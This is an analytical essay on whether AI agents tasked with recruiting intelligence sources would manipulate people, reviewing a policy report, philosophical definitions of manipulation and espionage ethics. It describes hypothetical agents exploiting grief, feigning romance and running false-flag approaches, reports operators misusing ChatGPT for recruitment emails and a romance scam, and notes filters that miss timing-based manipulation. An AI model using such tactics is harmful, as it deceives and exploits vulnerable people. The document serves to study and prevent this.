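# Manipulative persuasion by AI agents and how to prevent it

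## How intelligence officers recruit sources, and what an AI agent would take over

Intelligence services rely partly on secret sources, people who pass on information that their own government or organisation wants to keep hidden. A case officer finds, persuades and directs these sources. Now that language models can hold long, fluent conversations, services and the policy groups around them are discussing whether to hand part of that persuasion to AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps, using software tools and messages, with little supervision. Police forces and criminals also have uses for agents that can persuade. The danger is manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning instead of offering reasons the person can examine.

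In September 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US policy group that favours AI agents in espionage, published *The Digital Case Officer*, which describes software that would find, cultivate and help to recruit foreign sources. *The Digital Case Officer* also warns that, without explicit limits, such software could manipulate people in ways a human officer would refuse to.

### The recruitment cycle and its motives

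*An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, divides the work into six steps. An officer spots people who could meet an intelligence need, then assesses whether they have access to the information and what might move them. Next, the officer develops a relationship and finds out how the person responds to small requests. In the fourth step, recruitment, the person agrees to spy. The officer then trains and handles the source through meetings, tasks and debriefings, and finally passes the source to a colleague or ends the contact. (Intelligence writers often call the recruited person an "agent" or "asset"; "source" avoids confusion with software.) The source carries most of the risk. A source who is exposed usually loses their job and reputation, often goes to prison, and in some countries is killed.

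Officers learn the motives for taking that risk as MICE: money, ideology, coercion or compromise, and ego. Money is the most common motive in a US Defense Department study, cited by Burkett, of Americans who spied from 1947 onwards. Of those active in the first 32 years, 47 per cent gave money as their reason, and the share rose to 74 per cent among those exposed in the 1980s. Ideology can hold a source for longer than pay. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years and took no salary from Cuba. Ego covers vanity and also resentment, such as that of a military officer passed over for promotion.

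CIA training discourages coercion for a practical reason, according to Burkett. Coerced sources tend to be angry, do just enough to escape punishment, and may turn on the officer. An AI agent that scored well only when sources reported reliably for years would therefore have some reason to avoid blackmail, but it would have no such reason if it scored well for each person who agreed to become a source.

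Burkett thinks MICE is too simple to explain why people spy. In 1985 the CIA officer Aldrich Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington, intending to sell information once, for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the embassy's KGB counterintelligence chief, paid him without threatening him and told him that the KGB's one concern was his safety, and that it could not protect him without knowing who might expose him. Ames then wrote down the names of nearly every CIA source in the Soviet Union.

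Burkett recommends replacing MICE with six tendencies described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, abbreviated as RASCLS (reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment, liking, social proof). People return favours, defer to authority, value what is scarce, stay consistent with what they have already said, go along with those they like, and copy others. Burkett presents this approach as more humane, since officers who look only for weaknesses come to treat their sources as flawed people in need of control. But he also observes that swindlers use the same tendencies to lead people into acting against their own interests. Chinese interrogators in the Korean War used commitment by getting American prisoners to write down small criticisms of their country and then expand on them, until some confessed to war crimes. Burkett also lists a target's areas of low self-esteem among the "key pieces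 of knowledge for a recruiter". Human practice is therefore a flawed standard for judging an AI agent.

### Language models, agents and training by reward

A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions and answer questions. An ordinary chatbot replies to a message and waits for the next one. An AI agent runs the same kind of model in a loop. The model receives a goal and a description of the situation, produces an action such as a search or a message, receives the result, and produces the next action. With stored notes, the agent can resume a conversation weeks later without losing a detail.

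Developers can also train a model by reward, which is called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The objective is what the score measures. The method is useful because developers don't have to specify the behaviour in advance. For the same reason, anything they care about but leave out of the score has no effect on the training.

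SCSP proposes this method for its agent, which developers would train to "optimize toward successful recruitment outcomes while respecting certain constraints". The sentence does not name the constraints. Over many conversations, the agent would come to use the approaches that work best on each type of personality. SCSP would keep refining it with transcripts, officers' ratings and records of whether each source eventually proved productive.

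### The Digital Case Officer, stage by stage

SCSP opens with a short story, written by a language model and set in 2028. A case officer starts her day with the output of MARA, a system that spots potential sources by combing public, commercial and classified data for people whose online behaviour suggests they might be open to recruitment. It has flagged a mid-career researcher in a foreign ministry, code-named ALMOND, who has anonymously questioned the ethics of national research policy and shows signs of frustration and social withdrawal. To assess ALMOND, MARA compiles a profile of the researcher's suitability, access and motivation, computes a score and drafts a plan for making contact.

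The officer authorises the contact and development begins. MARA writes to ALMOND on a technical message board under an anonymous persona, sounding like a fellow specialist, and adapts to the replies. After about a week, ALMOND is willing to keep talking and offers a secure channel. The officer then takes over, with the full transcript and the software's assessment of ALMOND's mood. Posing as a visiting corporate recruiter, she meets ALMOND while MARA sends prompts to a device she is wearing. Afterwards she corrects the contact report MARA drafted, approves a profile of one of ALMOND's colleagues, and postpones approaching that colleague.

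Her decisions are about whether to move from one stage to the next. The story doesn't mention anyone approving the individual messages that ALMOND reads in that first week, although the system records them for audit. It also stops before anyone asks ALMOND to spy, so it doesn't show the pitch or the years of handling, when the source is in the most danger.

The later chapters describe these in more detail and give the software more freedom to act. For the pitch, a model could retrieve historical precedents or whistleblowers' accounts that suit the target's grievances. During handling, it could give the source security advice, watch for signs of stress and match payments to output. During debriefings, it could check the source's reporting and refine the questions. SCSP also imagines an "unconstrained" version that picks its own targets, sets the pace and tries another approach when one fails,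 and compares it to a self-driving car with a recruited source as the destination. SCSP does not recommend building that version; it wants an accountable officer to make the final choice of target and the decision to recruit. Between those two decisions, however, the agent could talk to people on its own, during the period when a person comes to trust whoever is writing.

SCSP contradicts itself on whether software can earn such trust. Its summary describes the agent building "rapport and trust" over long conversations. A few pages later, it says that winning the trust needed for someone to betray a country is a process "that an algorithm cannot perform".

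SCSP's figures for scale are also inconsistent. In the summary, it describes the agent running hundreds of these conversations at once. In the body, it gives "dozens" in one place and "dozens or hundreds" in another, and elsewhere describes a single officer overseeing dozens. It offers no measurements to support any of these figures. It reasons that computing power is the only limit, which is plausible for sending messages but gives little indication of how many would help recruit a source. A romance scam described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) offers a rough comparison. The scam, probably run from Cambodia, combined an automated chatbot with human operators using ChatGPT. The scammers' records suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time, though OpenAI could not verify this figure. The operation still needed staff, and asking someone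 to send money is a smaller request than asking them to commit treason.

### The machine as adviser

Mulligan (2026), a former CIA case officer now at the RAND Corporation, would have officers talk to sources themselves, with AI advising them. His *Espionage in Our AI Future*, in the March issue of *Studies in Intelligence*, is about what officers ought to do with AI and makes few claims about what they already do. He imagines a model that developers have tuned to be persuasive. Before a meeting, the officer would give it the source's social media posts, the service's own cables and some political context, and it would advise on wording, topics to avoid and likely objections. During the meeting, advice could arrive through an earpiece or augmented-reality glasses. He makes an exception for walk-ins, strangers who turn up at a station offering secrets. Most are fabricators, disturbed people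 or plants by a hostile service, so he suggests that an AI could handle the first contact, screening these volunteers rather than recruiting them, so that officers need not expose themselves.

A Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Human Intelligence Operations*, reaches a similar division of labour, with AI as a "force multiplier" rather than a replacement for officers. An officer can decline to use a cruel suggestion, but the model is no less likely to produce one, because a model tuned for persuasive power has much the same objective whether it talks to the source directly or advises an officer through an earpiece. The officer also has little time to weigh suggestions in the middle of a difficult meeting.

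Mulligan also gives a reason to doubt that remote courtship will keep working. Someone who hears an argument for a claim cannot separate the part that tracks whether the claim is true from the part that is pure persuasion. As tailoring increases the second part, she should let the whole argument move her less. If people do reason like this, messages on a screen will become less persuasive and meetings in person more persuasive, which favours the human officer. But the lonely or aggrieved people MARA is built to find may not reason like this.

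### Documented use

Little is publicly known about how intelligence agencies use AI to recruit sources, mainly because of secrecy. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, found that intelligence agencies appear to use AI in many ways, almost entirely out of public view. The uses that have become public are in the early stages of the recruitment cycle. Intelligence Online's *Comment l'IA peut aider le renseignement européen à recruter des taupes* reported in October 2026 that several European services were testing a tool that spots potential recruits in the Russian services but does not converse with them. It draws on data from Moscow's Bauman university, a training ground for Russian military intelligence.

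In the best-documented attempt at contact, people ran the operation and used ChatGPT to write the emails. The users, probably operating from China, drafted English emails to US state officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. Writing on behalf of a supposed Hong Kong consultancy, they praised the recipient's public-sector background and offered well-paid but vaguely described advisory work. One user also asked for help installing live face-swapping software. OpenAI banned the small set of accounts involved and judged that the pattern pointed to possible recruitment by a foreign intelligence service. It could not establish that the users had sent the emails, and it found no sign that anyone had replied.

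SCSP's survey of rivals covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and much of it is conjecture. For example, it cites Israel's Shin Bet security service on Iranian operatives who posed as Israelis online to recruit spies in 2024, then adds that automated replies and mood analysis "could all be in the Iranian toolkit". *From Human Proxies to Autonomous Adaptation*, an October 2026 commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, forecasts that AI agents could make Russia's networks of disposable saboteurs cheaper and more persistent.

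The evidence is weaker still for extremist groups. SCSP mentions extremists only as people an intelligence service might approach. The closest case in OpenAI's report involves an alleged cult. Russian-speaking users in a network that defended the cult's arrested leader asked ChatGPT for outreach messages to promote women's groups, on themes that press reports had linked to the cult's recruiting. OpenAI could not confirm what the groups were.

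The CIA has publicly discussed AI agents, but not using them to recruit sources. Defense One (2026) reported in April that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said it had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and that officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade. None of these accounts shows an AI agent taking a person from a first message to an agreement to spy.

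### The warning as an argument

In its chapter on ethics, SCSP warns that, if nobody sets explicit ethical limits, such a system "could pursue amoral strategies of manipulation that a human officer would reject". The executive summary repeats the warning in nearly the same words and gives the example of using someone's personal tragedy. The chapter explains that the AI might calculate that a target's tragedy or emotional vulnerability offers "the most efficient path to recruitment". It also gives the example of an AI that pretends to be in love with the target. SCSP cites no experiment for any of this and leaves most of its reasoning unstated. The full argument requires four premises.

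1. The agent selects whatever raises its objective, which here is successful recruitment.
2. Some manipulation raises that objective.
3. The objective does not count the wrong done to the person.
4. Nothing else restrains the agent as conscience restrains an officer.

If all four premises are true, the agent will sometimes manipulate people where an officer would have refused. Guardrails are meant to make the third or fourth premise false.

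The second premise requires only that manipulation works better than honest argument on some people, even if not on average, and that the agent can identify those people, which is the purpose of the profiling stage. The first premise is an idealisation, because a trained model acts on habits formed by past scoring and may never calculate anything like the best route to a recruitment.

The third premise depends on how the service measures success. SCSP's plan to record whether a source proves productive would count against blackmail, for the practical reasons Burkett gives, but not against a warm, patient persona that used someone's bereavement to recruit them, since that person might report faithfully for years.

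SCSP supports the fourth premise by pointing out that an AI feels neither empathy nor remorse. But an AI can be restrained without having feelings. When a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, the model refused, though the user's later reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without its help. However, ChatGPT did write the consultancy's letters to American officials. A flattering offer of paid work need not look suspicious, and OpenAI conceded that some of the requests resembled ordinary recruitment drafting.

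## What separates manipulation from persuasion, deception and coercion

If the supposed Hong Kong consultancy was a front for an intelligence service, the people behind it were trying to deceive American officials. Whether they were also trying to manipulate the officials depends on how manipulation is defined, and philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several definitions that give different answers. Anyone who wants to stop an AI agent from manipulating people has to pick one, because developers can only train or test an agent against a written rule.

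### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudges

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a car dealership whose manager wants her sales team to work late. She can argue that customers shop into the evening in summer, so longer hours would bring in more commission. If that fails, she can offer overtime pay. Both are rational persuasion, which is influence through reasons and evidence that a person can examine and reject. The argument changes how the staff see their options, while the overtime pay changes the options themselves. In both cases, she acts openly and they can say no.

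If she threatens to sack anyone who goes home, that is coercion, which is influence by threat or by removing acceptable options. The philosopher Joel Rudinow calls an incentive irresistible when only "heroism, madness, or something similarly extraordinary" would let a person refuse it. Whether an incentive is irresistible depends partly on the person's circumstances, since a salesman with another job lined up can ignore the threat. Coercion leaves a person's judgement intact and relies on it, because a threat has no effect on someone who doesn't understand it.

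Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. The manager deceives her staff if she has no authority to sack them. People can also deceive with true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real, recent crashes. Most writers treat deception as one form of manipulation. Manipulation is the wider category because it can also work on feelings. For example, someone can win a quarrel by bringing up their partner's unrelated offence from last week, knowing that the partner still feels guilty about it, without causing any false belief.

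A nudge, a term popularised by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, is a change in how choices are presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding anything or much changing the costs. A common example is putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives a harder case: patients seem more willing to have an operation when the surgeon mentions a 90 per cent survival rate rather than a 10 per cent death rate. An agent explaining the risks of spying would face the same choice of wording. Defenders of nudging reply that the surgeon has to put the figure one way or the other, but having to choose doesn't make every choice acceptable. A passenger on a packed train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival out through the closing doors. Susser and colleagues count a nudge as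 manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people decide. By that test, a nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it is visible and doesn't exploit such a weakness.

Many AI researchers use "persuasion" more broadly. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) uses the word for both rational persuasion and manipulation, so a model found to be "persuasive" in this sense may have used either.

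### Four test cases

The definitions agree about lies and threats but disagree about approaches like some of those below. In each of these invented examples, an AI agent working for an intelligence service tries to recruit a foreign official.

- Case A: The official's wife has just died. The agent writes to him this week because his profile suggests that he will be lonely and easier to win over. It tells him truthfully which service it works for and what it wants, but not why it is writing now.
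- Case B: The agent writes to the official for months as a woman who has fallen in love with him, and then asks for documents.
- Case C: The official's child is seriously ill and can't get the necessary treatment at home. The agent says which service it works for and offers the treatment in exchange for secrets. The offer is genuine, and the service did nothing to cause the illness or the shortage.
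- Case D: The agent gives the official good reasons to help a human rights group, and she sends the group documents. The group is a front for the service. This is a "false flag" approach, in which the recruiter lies about whom the source will be helping.

### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone's decision in a way that the person is not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. Whether the decision is good or bad does not determine whether the influence is manipulation. Suppose a woman loves martinis but ought not to drink. If her friends wave martinis in front of her and she gives in, they have not manipulated her, because she could see what they were doing. Now suppose she plans to spend the evening drinking, and other friends secretly arrange for her to come across articles about the calories in alcohol. If she decides not to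 drink because of them, those friends have manipulated her, even though she would agree that it was the better decision.

Case A resembles one of their real examples, a leaked Facebook document that reportedly described how advertisers could reach teenagers at moments when they felt worthless. (Facebook denied offering this.) The widower doesn't know why the message came this week, so the agent is manipulating him. If the agent admitted that it had chosen the week because of the funeral, its influence would no longer be hidden, and on this account it would not be manipulating him. Cases B and D are manipulation because the agent hides who is writing and why. The official in case D had good reasons for what she thought she was doing, but she assumed, as people ordinarily do, that the group was what it claimed to be.

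The agent hides nothing in case C, so it must be either persuading or coercing the parent, and it is hard to say which. Susser and colleagues treat offering an irresistible incentive and removing the acceptable alternatives as the same thing, but the agent in case C may be doing only the first. Refusing the offer might well take heroism, but the offer takes nothing away, since a parent who refuses it is no worse off than before.

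The main objection to this account is that people often manipulate each other openly. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York, so he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She sees what he is doing, feels guilty anyway and cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues would reply that if she couldn't resist, he coerced her, and if she could, he merely moved her with a bad reason. This saves the definition, but only by denying that a blatant guilt trip is manipulation. It would also mean that an agent isn't manipulating a wavering source when it openly reminds him, day after day, of everything the service has done for him.

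Klenk concedes that requiring manipulation to be hidden solves a real problem. An influence that people can see looks like persuasion if they go along with it willingly, and like coercion if they give in against their will. Anyone who drops the requirement has to explain how manipulation differs from both.

Engineers still use versions of this definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests an interface for exposing manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that the user can't see. Researchers can apply that definition in an experiment by giving a model a secret goal and measuring how far users' beliefs move. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written to sharpen the wording of the EU's law, is more cautious and treats covertness as a good but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation. A monitor that looked only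 for concealment would miss the father's guilt trip.

The account is hard to apply to software because Susser and colleagues require that somebody intend the influence to be hidden. In cases B and D the service could have that intention, if it designed the false persona or the front group. In case A, nobody may have it. If the agent learned through reward that messages sent after a funeral get more replies, no person decided to conceal the timing, and it is unclear whether the agent did. Susser and colleagues also have a looser notion, the "manipulative practice", meaning a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. They introduced it because effects on victims are hard to prove, but it would also let an inspector hold the service responsible for what its agent had learned.

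### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. For example, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and emotions should fit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs about his wife and a jealousy that nothing she has done justifies.

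The feigned romance in case B gives the official a false belief and an affection for someone who doesn't exist. The official in case D has one false belief, about whom she is helping, which is enough to make the agent's conduct manipulative. In case C the parent believes something true and is frightened for good reason, so the agent is not manipulating anyone. Case A is less clear. The widower's grief is appropriate, and the agent did not cause it. If the messages made his loss seem relevant to whether he should spy, they would be manipulative. If the agent picked the week and then argued honestly, they might not be. The philosopher Michael Cholbi makes an addition that fits this case better. He argues that people whose resistance has been worn down may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values, and that such intentions are faulty too.

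In Noggle's 1996 version, the manipulator decides what counts as faulty. The father in Barnhill's example thinks his daughter should feel guilty, so by that standard he isn't manipulating her. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, objects to letting the influencer's beliefs determine what counts as manipulation, whether or not those beliefs are sound. The problem is worse with software, since an agent may have no view about what anyone ought to feel. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, use an objective standard, which is easier to apply to a machine. A tester can compare what the official in case D believes about the human rights group with the facts. Emotions are harder to check, because someone would have to decide how guilty a source ought to feel about wanting to stop.

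Noggle's account also has trouble with nagging and peer pressure, which can work without putting anything false or inappropriate into a person's head. He responded in 2025 with the Mistake Account, which holds that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, and that this is a mistake just as a false belief is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it an open question whether this will convince anyone. The Mistake Account also complicates case C. The agent may have manipulated a parent who thinks it would be wrong to betray the country even for a sick child, but does it anyway. It has not manipulated a parent who accepts the same offer believing that the child comes first, though nobody could tell the two cases apart by reading the agent's messages.

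### Indifference to reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulators choose a method because it works and don't care whether it shows the other person a reason to do what they want. He first called this "carelessness" but switched to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because the first word suggested laziness and manipulators are often meticulous. He compares them to people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. These people aren't necessarily trying to make anyone believe something false, but they choose what to share without considering whether it's true.

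This account suits software well. As Klenk sets it out in *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a Cardiff University blog post, it requires only that the influence be non-accidental, which we can establish by looking at what a system optimises for. Klenk had already argued in *Digital Well-Being and Manipulation Online* (2020) that some algorithms that choose what people see on social media manipulate their users, because the algorithms' influence isn't meant to reveal the users' reasons.

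By this standard the agent manipulates people in cases A, B and D. Admitting the timing in case A would not change this, since the agent would still have chosen the week for its effect. The good reasons it gives in case D are reasons to help a human rights group, not a foreign service. Whether the offer in case C is manipulative depends on who makes it. A human officer might explain the treatment and what she wants in return because she wants the parent to weigh one against the other. An agent trained only to recruit would make the same offer because such offers had scored well in training, and it would have feigned love if that had scored better. So the agent would be manipulating the parent even if it used the same words as the officer.

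If Klenk's account is right, an agent trained only to recruit people manipulates them even when it argues honestly. That may be too broad, since a candidate who dresses up for an interview also chooses what will impress over what will inform, and few people would call that manipulation. But Klenk's account and the third premise of SCSP's warning both locate the fault in an objective that leaves the person out. An engineer who accepted the account would have to change the training reward so that the score depended partly on whether people understood what they were agreeing to.

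### Systems that act as if they intended it

Carroll and colleagues wanted to characterize manipulation by systems that nobody designed to manipulate people. They drew four factors from earlier definitions of manipulation: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to behave in some way if doing so increases its reward during training. Researchers can find incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's actions, through whatever they affect, to the reward. If a path passes through a person's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change that state of mind. For a recruiting agent, such a path might run from a message to an official's loneliness, then to his agreement, and then to the reward. An incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, because the system may never have come across it in training.

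Under this definition, a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which doesn't require it to have a mind. One possible test, inspired by criminal law, is whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. Another is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. For example, a tester could train an agent on simulated officials who are no easier to recruit after a bereavement, then check whether it still times its messages to follow funerals.

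Covertness is a matter of degree and depends on how aware people are of the specific ways the system is trying to change them. Under one proposal, a system harms someone if it leaves them worse off overall than if it had not acted. Researchers using this definition must decide which changes in a person's beliefs or preferences are bad, which Carroll and colleagues expect to be politically fraught. They conclude that harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation.

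In their March 2023 preprint, they combined the other three factors into a definition. A system manipulates if it intentionally and covertly "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human". The words "as if" cover systems that have no real incentive. A recommendation program with random settings would count as manipulative if, by luck, it covertly influenced its users in many different situations in ways that kept them watching. It probably wouldn't count if it influenced one user in one situation and otherwise behaved randomly.

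So in case A, one letter to one widower proves little. A hundred letters, each sent within a fortnight of a funeral, would be strong evidence, but an inspector would need the records of the whole operation to find them. The other cases are simpler. The agent in case B keeps up a false persona for months, and the agent in case D conceals who will benefit. The parent in case C knows exactly how the service is trying to influence them. Carroll and colleagues would call this influence persuasion if the parent meaningfully assents to it, and coercion if it succeeds despite their explicit refusal.

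They also describe a serious flaw in their definition. For any behaviour *x*, one can invent an objective *f* that scores *x* as 1 and everything else as 0. A system that does *x* then looks as if it is pursuing *f*, so any influence would seem to have an incentive behind it. One remedy is to consider only objectives that are much shorter than a full list of the behaviour they describe. "Get people to agree to spy" passes this test if it accounts for thousands of different messages. The flaw matters less for a recruiting agent than for an unfamiliar system, because the service wrote the agent's objective and doesn't have to guess it. Carroll and colleagues kept the four factors in the published version but left the definition out.

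### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, define manipulative outputs, so their definition doesn't need to refer to the system's intentions. An output is manipulative if it meets three conditions. It is likely to shape someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. It works by misrepresenting information or by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (mental shortcuts). And it is likely to undermine the person's ability to decide for themselves.

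They distinguish process harm, the wrong done by the way someone is influenced, from outcome harm, the damage that follows from what the person then believes or does. In their scheme, rational persuasion involves no process harm, but it can still cause outcome harm, as when sound diet advice leads to an eating disorder. Manipulation involves process harm even when everything turns out well. The agent would still have wronged the official in case D even if she never got caught and her documents did some good. The parent in case C suffers no process harm from an open and truthful offer, but could spend decades in prison for accepting it.

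El-Sayed and colleagues focus on process harm, partly because technology companies had mostly dealt with outcomes and partly because outcomes vary from person to person. Counting calories, for example, helps some people but is dangerous for someone already underweight. In recruitment, the outcome may also come too late to correct the agent, since a source may be arrested years after the conversations that led to the arrest.

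They then ask how the influence works, and identify six mechanisms:

- building trust and rapport
- seeming human
- personalisation
- deception and lack of transparency
- manipulative strategies, such as stirring up fear or making people doubt their own judgement
- changing how choices are presented

Under each, they list features of a model that developers can look for. The persona in case B combines several, including simulated emotion, romantic hints and a false identity. False identity is also the main feature of case D.

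In case A the mechanism is personalisation, which El-Sayed and colleagues consider fairly harmless in itself. Giving someone with a history of burnout good reasons to take a break is both personalised and good advice. But personalisation makes manipulation more effective, for example by finding anxious people on whom fear will work. Case A is suspect because the agent uses the profile to find the week when the official is least able to decide well. Grief isn't obviously a bias or a heuristic, so the case fits their definition only loosely, although they say elsewhere that taking advantage of someone's emotions can be manipulation.

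Some of their mechanisms will be familiar to recruiters. Their section on trust and rapport relies on Robert Cialdini, whose six tendencies Burkett recommended to CIA officers. They say rapport can support both honest argument and manipulation. The two are often hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session.

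Case C falls outside their analysis. They treat exploitation, or taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances, as a separate form of influence that need not leave the person worse off. The offer to the parent fits that description well if it is unjust. They left exploitation out because, in 2024, they considered AI systems' capacity for it largely hypothetical. If a service authorised an agent to bargain with medical treatment, the agent would have that capacity.

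### What a rule would have to settle

| Is the agent manipulating the official? | Hidden influence | Faulty mental states (1996) | Indifference to reasons | "Acts as if" | Manipulative outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: grief | Yes, unless it admits the timing | Only if grief distorts the decision | Yes | Yes, if there is a pattern | Probably |
| B: feigned love | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
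| C: treatment for a child | No: persuasion or coercion | No | Yes, if trained only to recruit | No: persuasion or coercion | No: perhaps exploitation |
| D: false flag | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agreement about cases B and D is awkward for an intelligence service, because officers routinely work under false identities. In SCSP's story, the software MARA hides its identity and purpose from ALMOND, starting with its first message. A rule against hidden influence would forbid the whole week of conversation. A service might want to allow a false name but forbid a false romance, or allow a false employer but forbid lying about which country the source will be helping. None of these accounts distinguishes the lies a service might allow from those it might forbid, so the service would have to do so on moral grounds, after deciding whether some manipulation can be justified.

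For case A, an engineer could require the agent to disclose why it is writing now, which would satisfy Susser and colleagues but not Klenk. The engineer could instead forbid the agent from approaching people for some months after a bereavement. That rule would be easier to check and would protect the widower whichever account is right.

The choice of definition also affects where a safeguard has to operate. A filter that reads one message at a time can catch a declaration of love from a machine, but it will probably miss case A, where each message may be unobjectionable and the evidence is in the timing. If indifference is the problem, no filter will solve it, because the fault is in the training objective. Even a well-written rule against manipulation may not cover case C. A service that thinks it wrong to offer a child's treatment in exchange for secrets will need a separate rule about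 exploiting people's needs.

Some philosophers doubt that an exact definition of manipulation is possible or necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen thinks that cases shade into one another with no clear boundary, and Barnhill suggests that applied ethics can often do without a definition. Instead, we can identify the specific feature of an influence that bothers people and ask whether it is wrong. An engineer could follow Barnhill and write a list of forbidden acts, such as professing love or lying about who will benefit. Such a list is easy to test against, but an agent trained by reward may find an effective tactic that the list omits.

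## Ethical frameworks for judging how a source is recruited

A list of forbidden acts needs a reason for each entry. In espionage, dishonesty alone can't be the reason, because that would rule out most of what officers do. *Responsible Peacemakers* (Scherf, 2026) quotes James Olson, who worked undercover for the CIA for decades, on his "entire CIA career lying, cheating, stealing, manipulating, deceiving". Olson still thinks he acted rightly, because he believed his work was consistent with just war theory. According to *The Justification for Harm and Intelligence Ethics* (Randall, 2020), many writers on espionage begin by observing that it characteristically harms people, which is normally a reason not to do it. They then disagree about what could outweigh or cancel that reason.

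The four test cases leave out why the service wants the secrets, and some of the answers depend on that. So suppose each official knows that their government is preparing a surprise invasion, but didn't plan it. The service has good evidence of this and would use the warning to protect civilians. These assumptions favour the service, and most real recruitments have less at stake.

### Professional principles

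Appendix B of SCSP's report collects the norms that American and British intelligence services claim to follow. It relies heavily on David Perry, who has written on the ethics of recruiting and handling sources.

Officers should first consider necessity and proportionality, which means using the least harmful method that will work and going ahead only if the expected benefit outweighs the harm. SCSP suggests that sending a deepfake avatar to recruit a low-level source might fail this test.

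The principle of consent is weaker here than in medicine. SCSP concedes that espionage rarely allows fully informed consent, but it expects services to make sure sources understand the risks. Officers should prefer volunteers to people they have coerced or duped, and should never promise what they can't deliver.

The limits on impersonation mostly protect institutions. Intelligence officers may lie to adversaries, but not to Congress or the courts, and they should not pose as clergy or journalists. If officers often posed as journalists, the public would trust the press less and real journalists abroad would be in more danger.

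The duty of care protects the source and continues after the work ends. The service should train its sources, avoid pushing them into extreme danger, get them and their families out if they are about to be exposed, and keep its promises. SCSP extends this protection even to sources who turned out to be dishonest or useless.

Some groups are off limits, including children and people with severe mental incapacity. Since the 1970s, CIA policy has also barred using Peace Corps volunteers, clergy and American journalists, though only the highest officials can waive this rule. Officers may recruit refugees and very poor people, but must not take "undue advantage of desperation".

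These principles would allow the open offer of treatment for a sick child (case C) if the parent understood the danger and the service kept its word, although SCSP doesn't explain when an advantage becomes undue. They would forbid the approach timed to a bereavement (case A) and the feigned romance (case B), both of which match SCSP's examples of unacceptable conduct.

Appendix B is inconsistent on the false flag (case D). In one passage SCSP, citing Perry, calls false flags morally grey and says that services use them sparingly. In another, also citing Perry, it says that nobody should be duped into committing a crime for an agency without understanding why. The official in case D may know that she is breaking the law, but she doesn't know that she is doing it for a foreign service, so an engineer could not write one rule that satisfied both passages.

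### Using people as means

Immanuel Kant called espionage an "infernal art" (Fabre, 2024, *Espionage, Ethics, and Law*). His best-known moral principle is that we must never treat people merely as means to our ends. Using people is not wrong in itself. A passenger uses a taxi driver, but the driver knows what the passenger wants and has agreed to the fare. Deceived people can't agree in this way, because they are mistaken about what they are agreeing to.

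Kantians would therefore reject cases B and D, where the officials are wrong about whom they are helping. Case A is less clear-cut, because the agent is open about everything except its timing. But the service chose the timing to weaken the widower's ability to refuse while appearing to respect it, and Kantians would object to that too.

A useful question for case C, from Petkus's *Ethics of Human Intelligence Operations* (2010), is whether the officer and the source deal with each other as "free, responsible adults wherein no one is exploited". Petkus mentions a novel by Gene Coyle in which a case officer recruits people by finding out what they dream of, such as resettlement in the West or security for their children, and offering it in exchange for secrets. Petkus thinks such a trade is less prone to exploitation because each side gets something in return. The parent in case C also gets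 something in return and knows the terms, but a dream of living abroad is far easier to give up than a child's life. Kantians could disagree about whether an agreement is free when refusing it would have such severe consequences.

Applied strictly, the Kantian view would rule out most secret recruitment, since Petkus finds an element of manipulation in every technique for recruiting and managing sources. Fabre points to a possible exception: if deceiving someone is wrong because it treats him as a mere means, we don't wrong a person who poses a threat when we deceive him to stop it. That would let a service deceive a general planning an invasion, but not obviously a widower who has merely heard about the plan.

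### Weighing the consequences

A consequentialist judges an act by its results for everyone it affects, including the source. A consequentialist would probably approve of a feigned romance if it were the only way to get the warning and the warning saved thousands of lives. The same goes for the false flag and the message after the funeral. Case C looks better still, because the child gets treatment, though the parent may go to prison.

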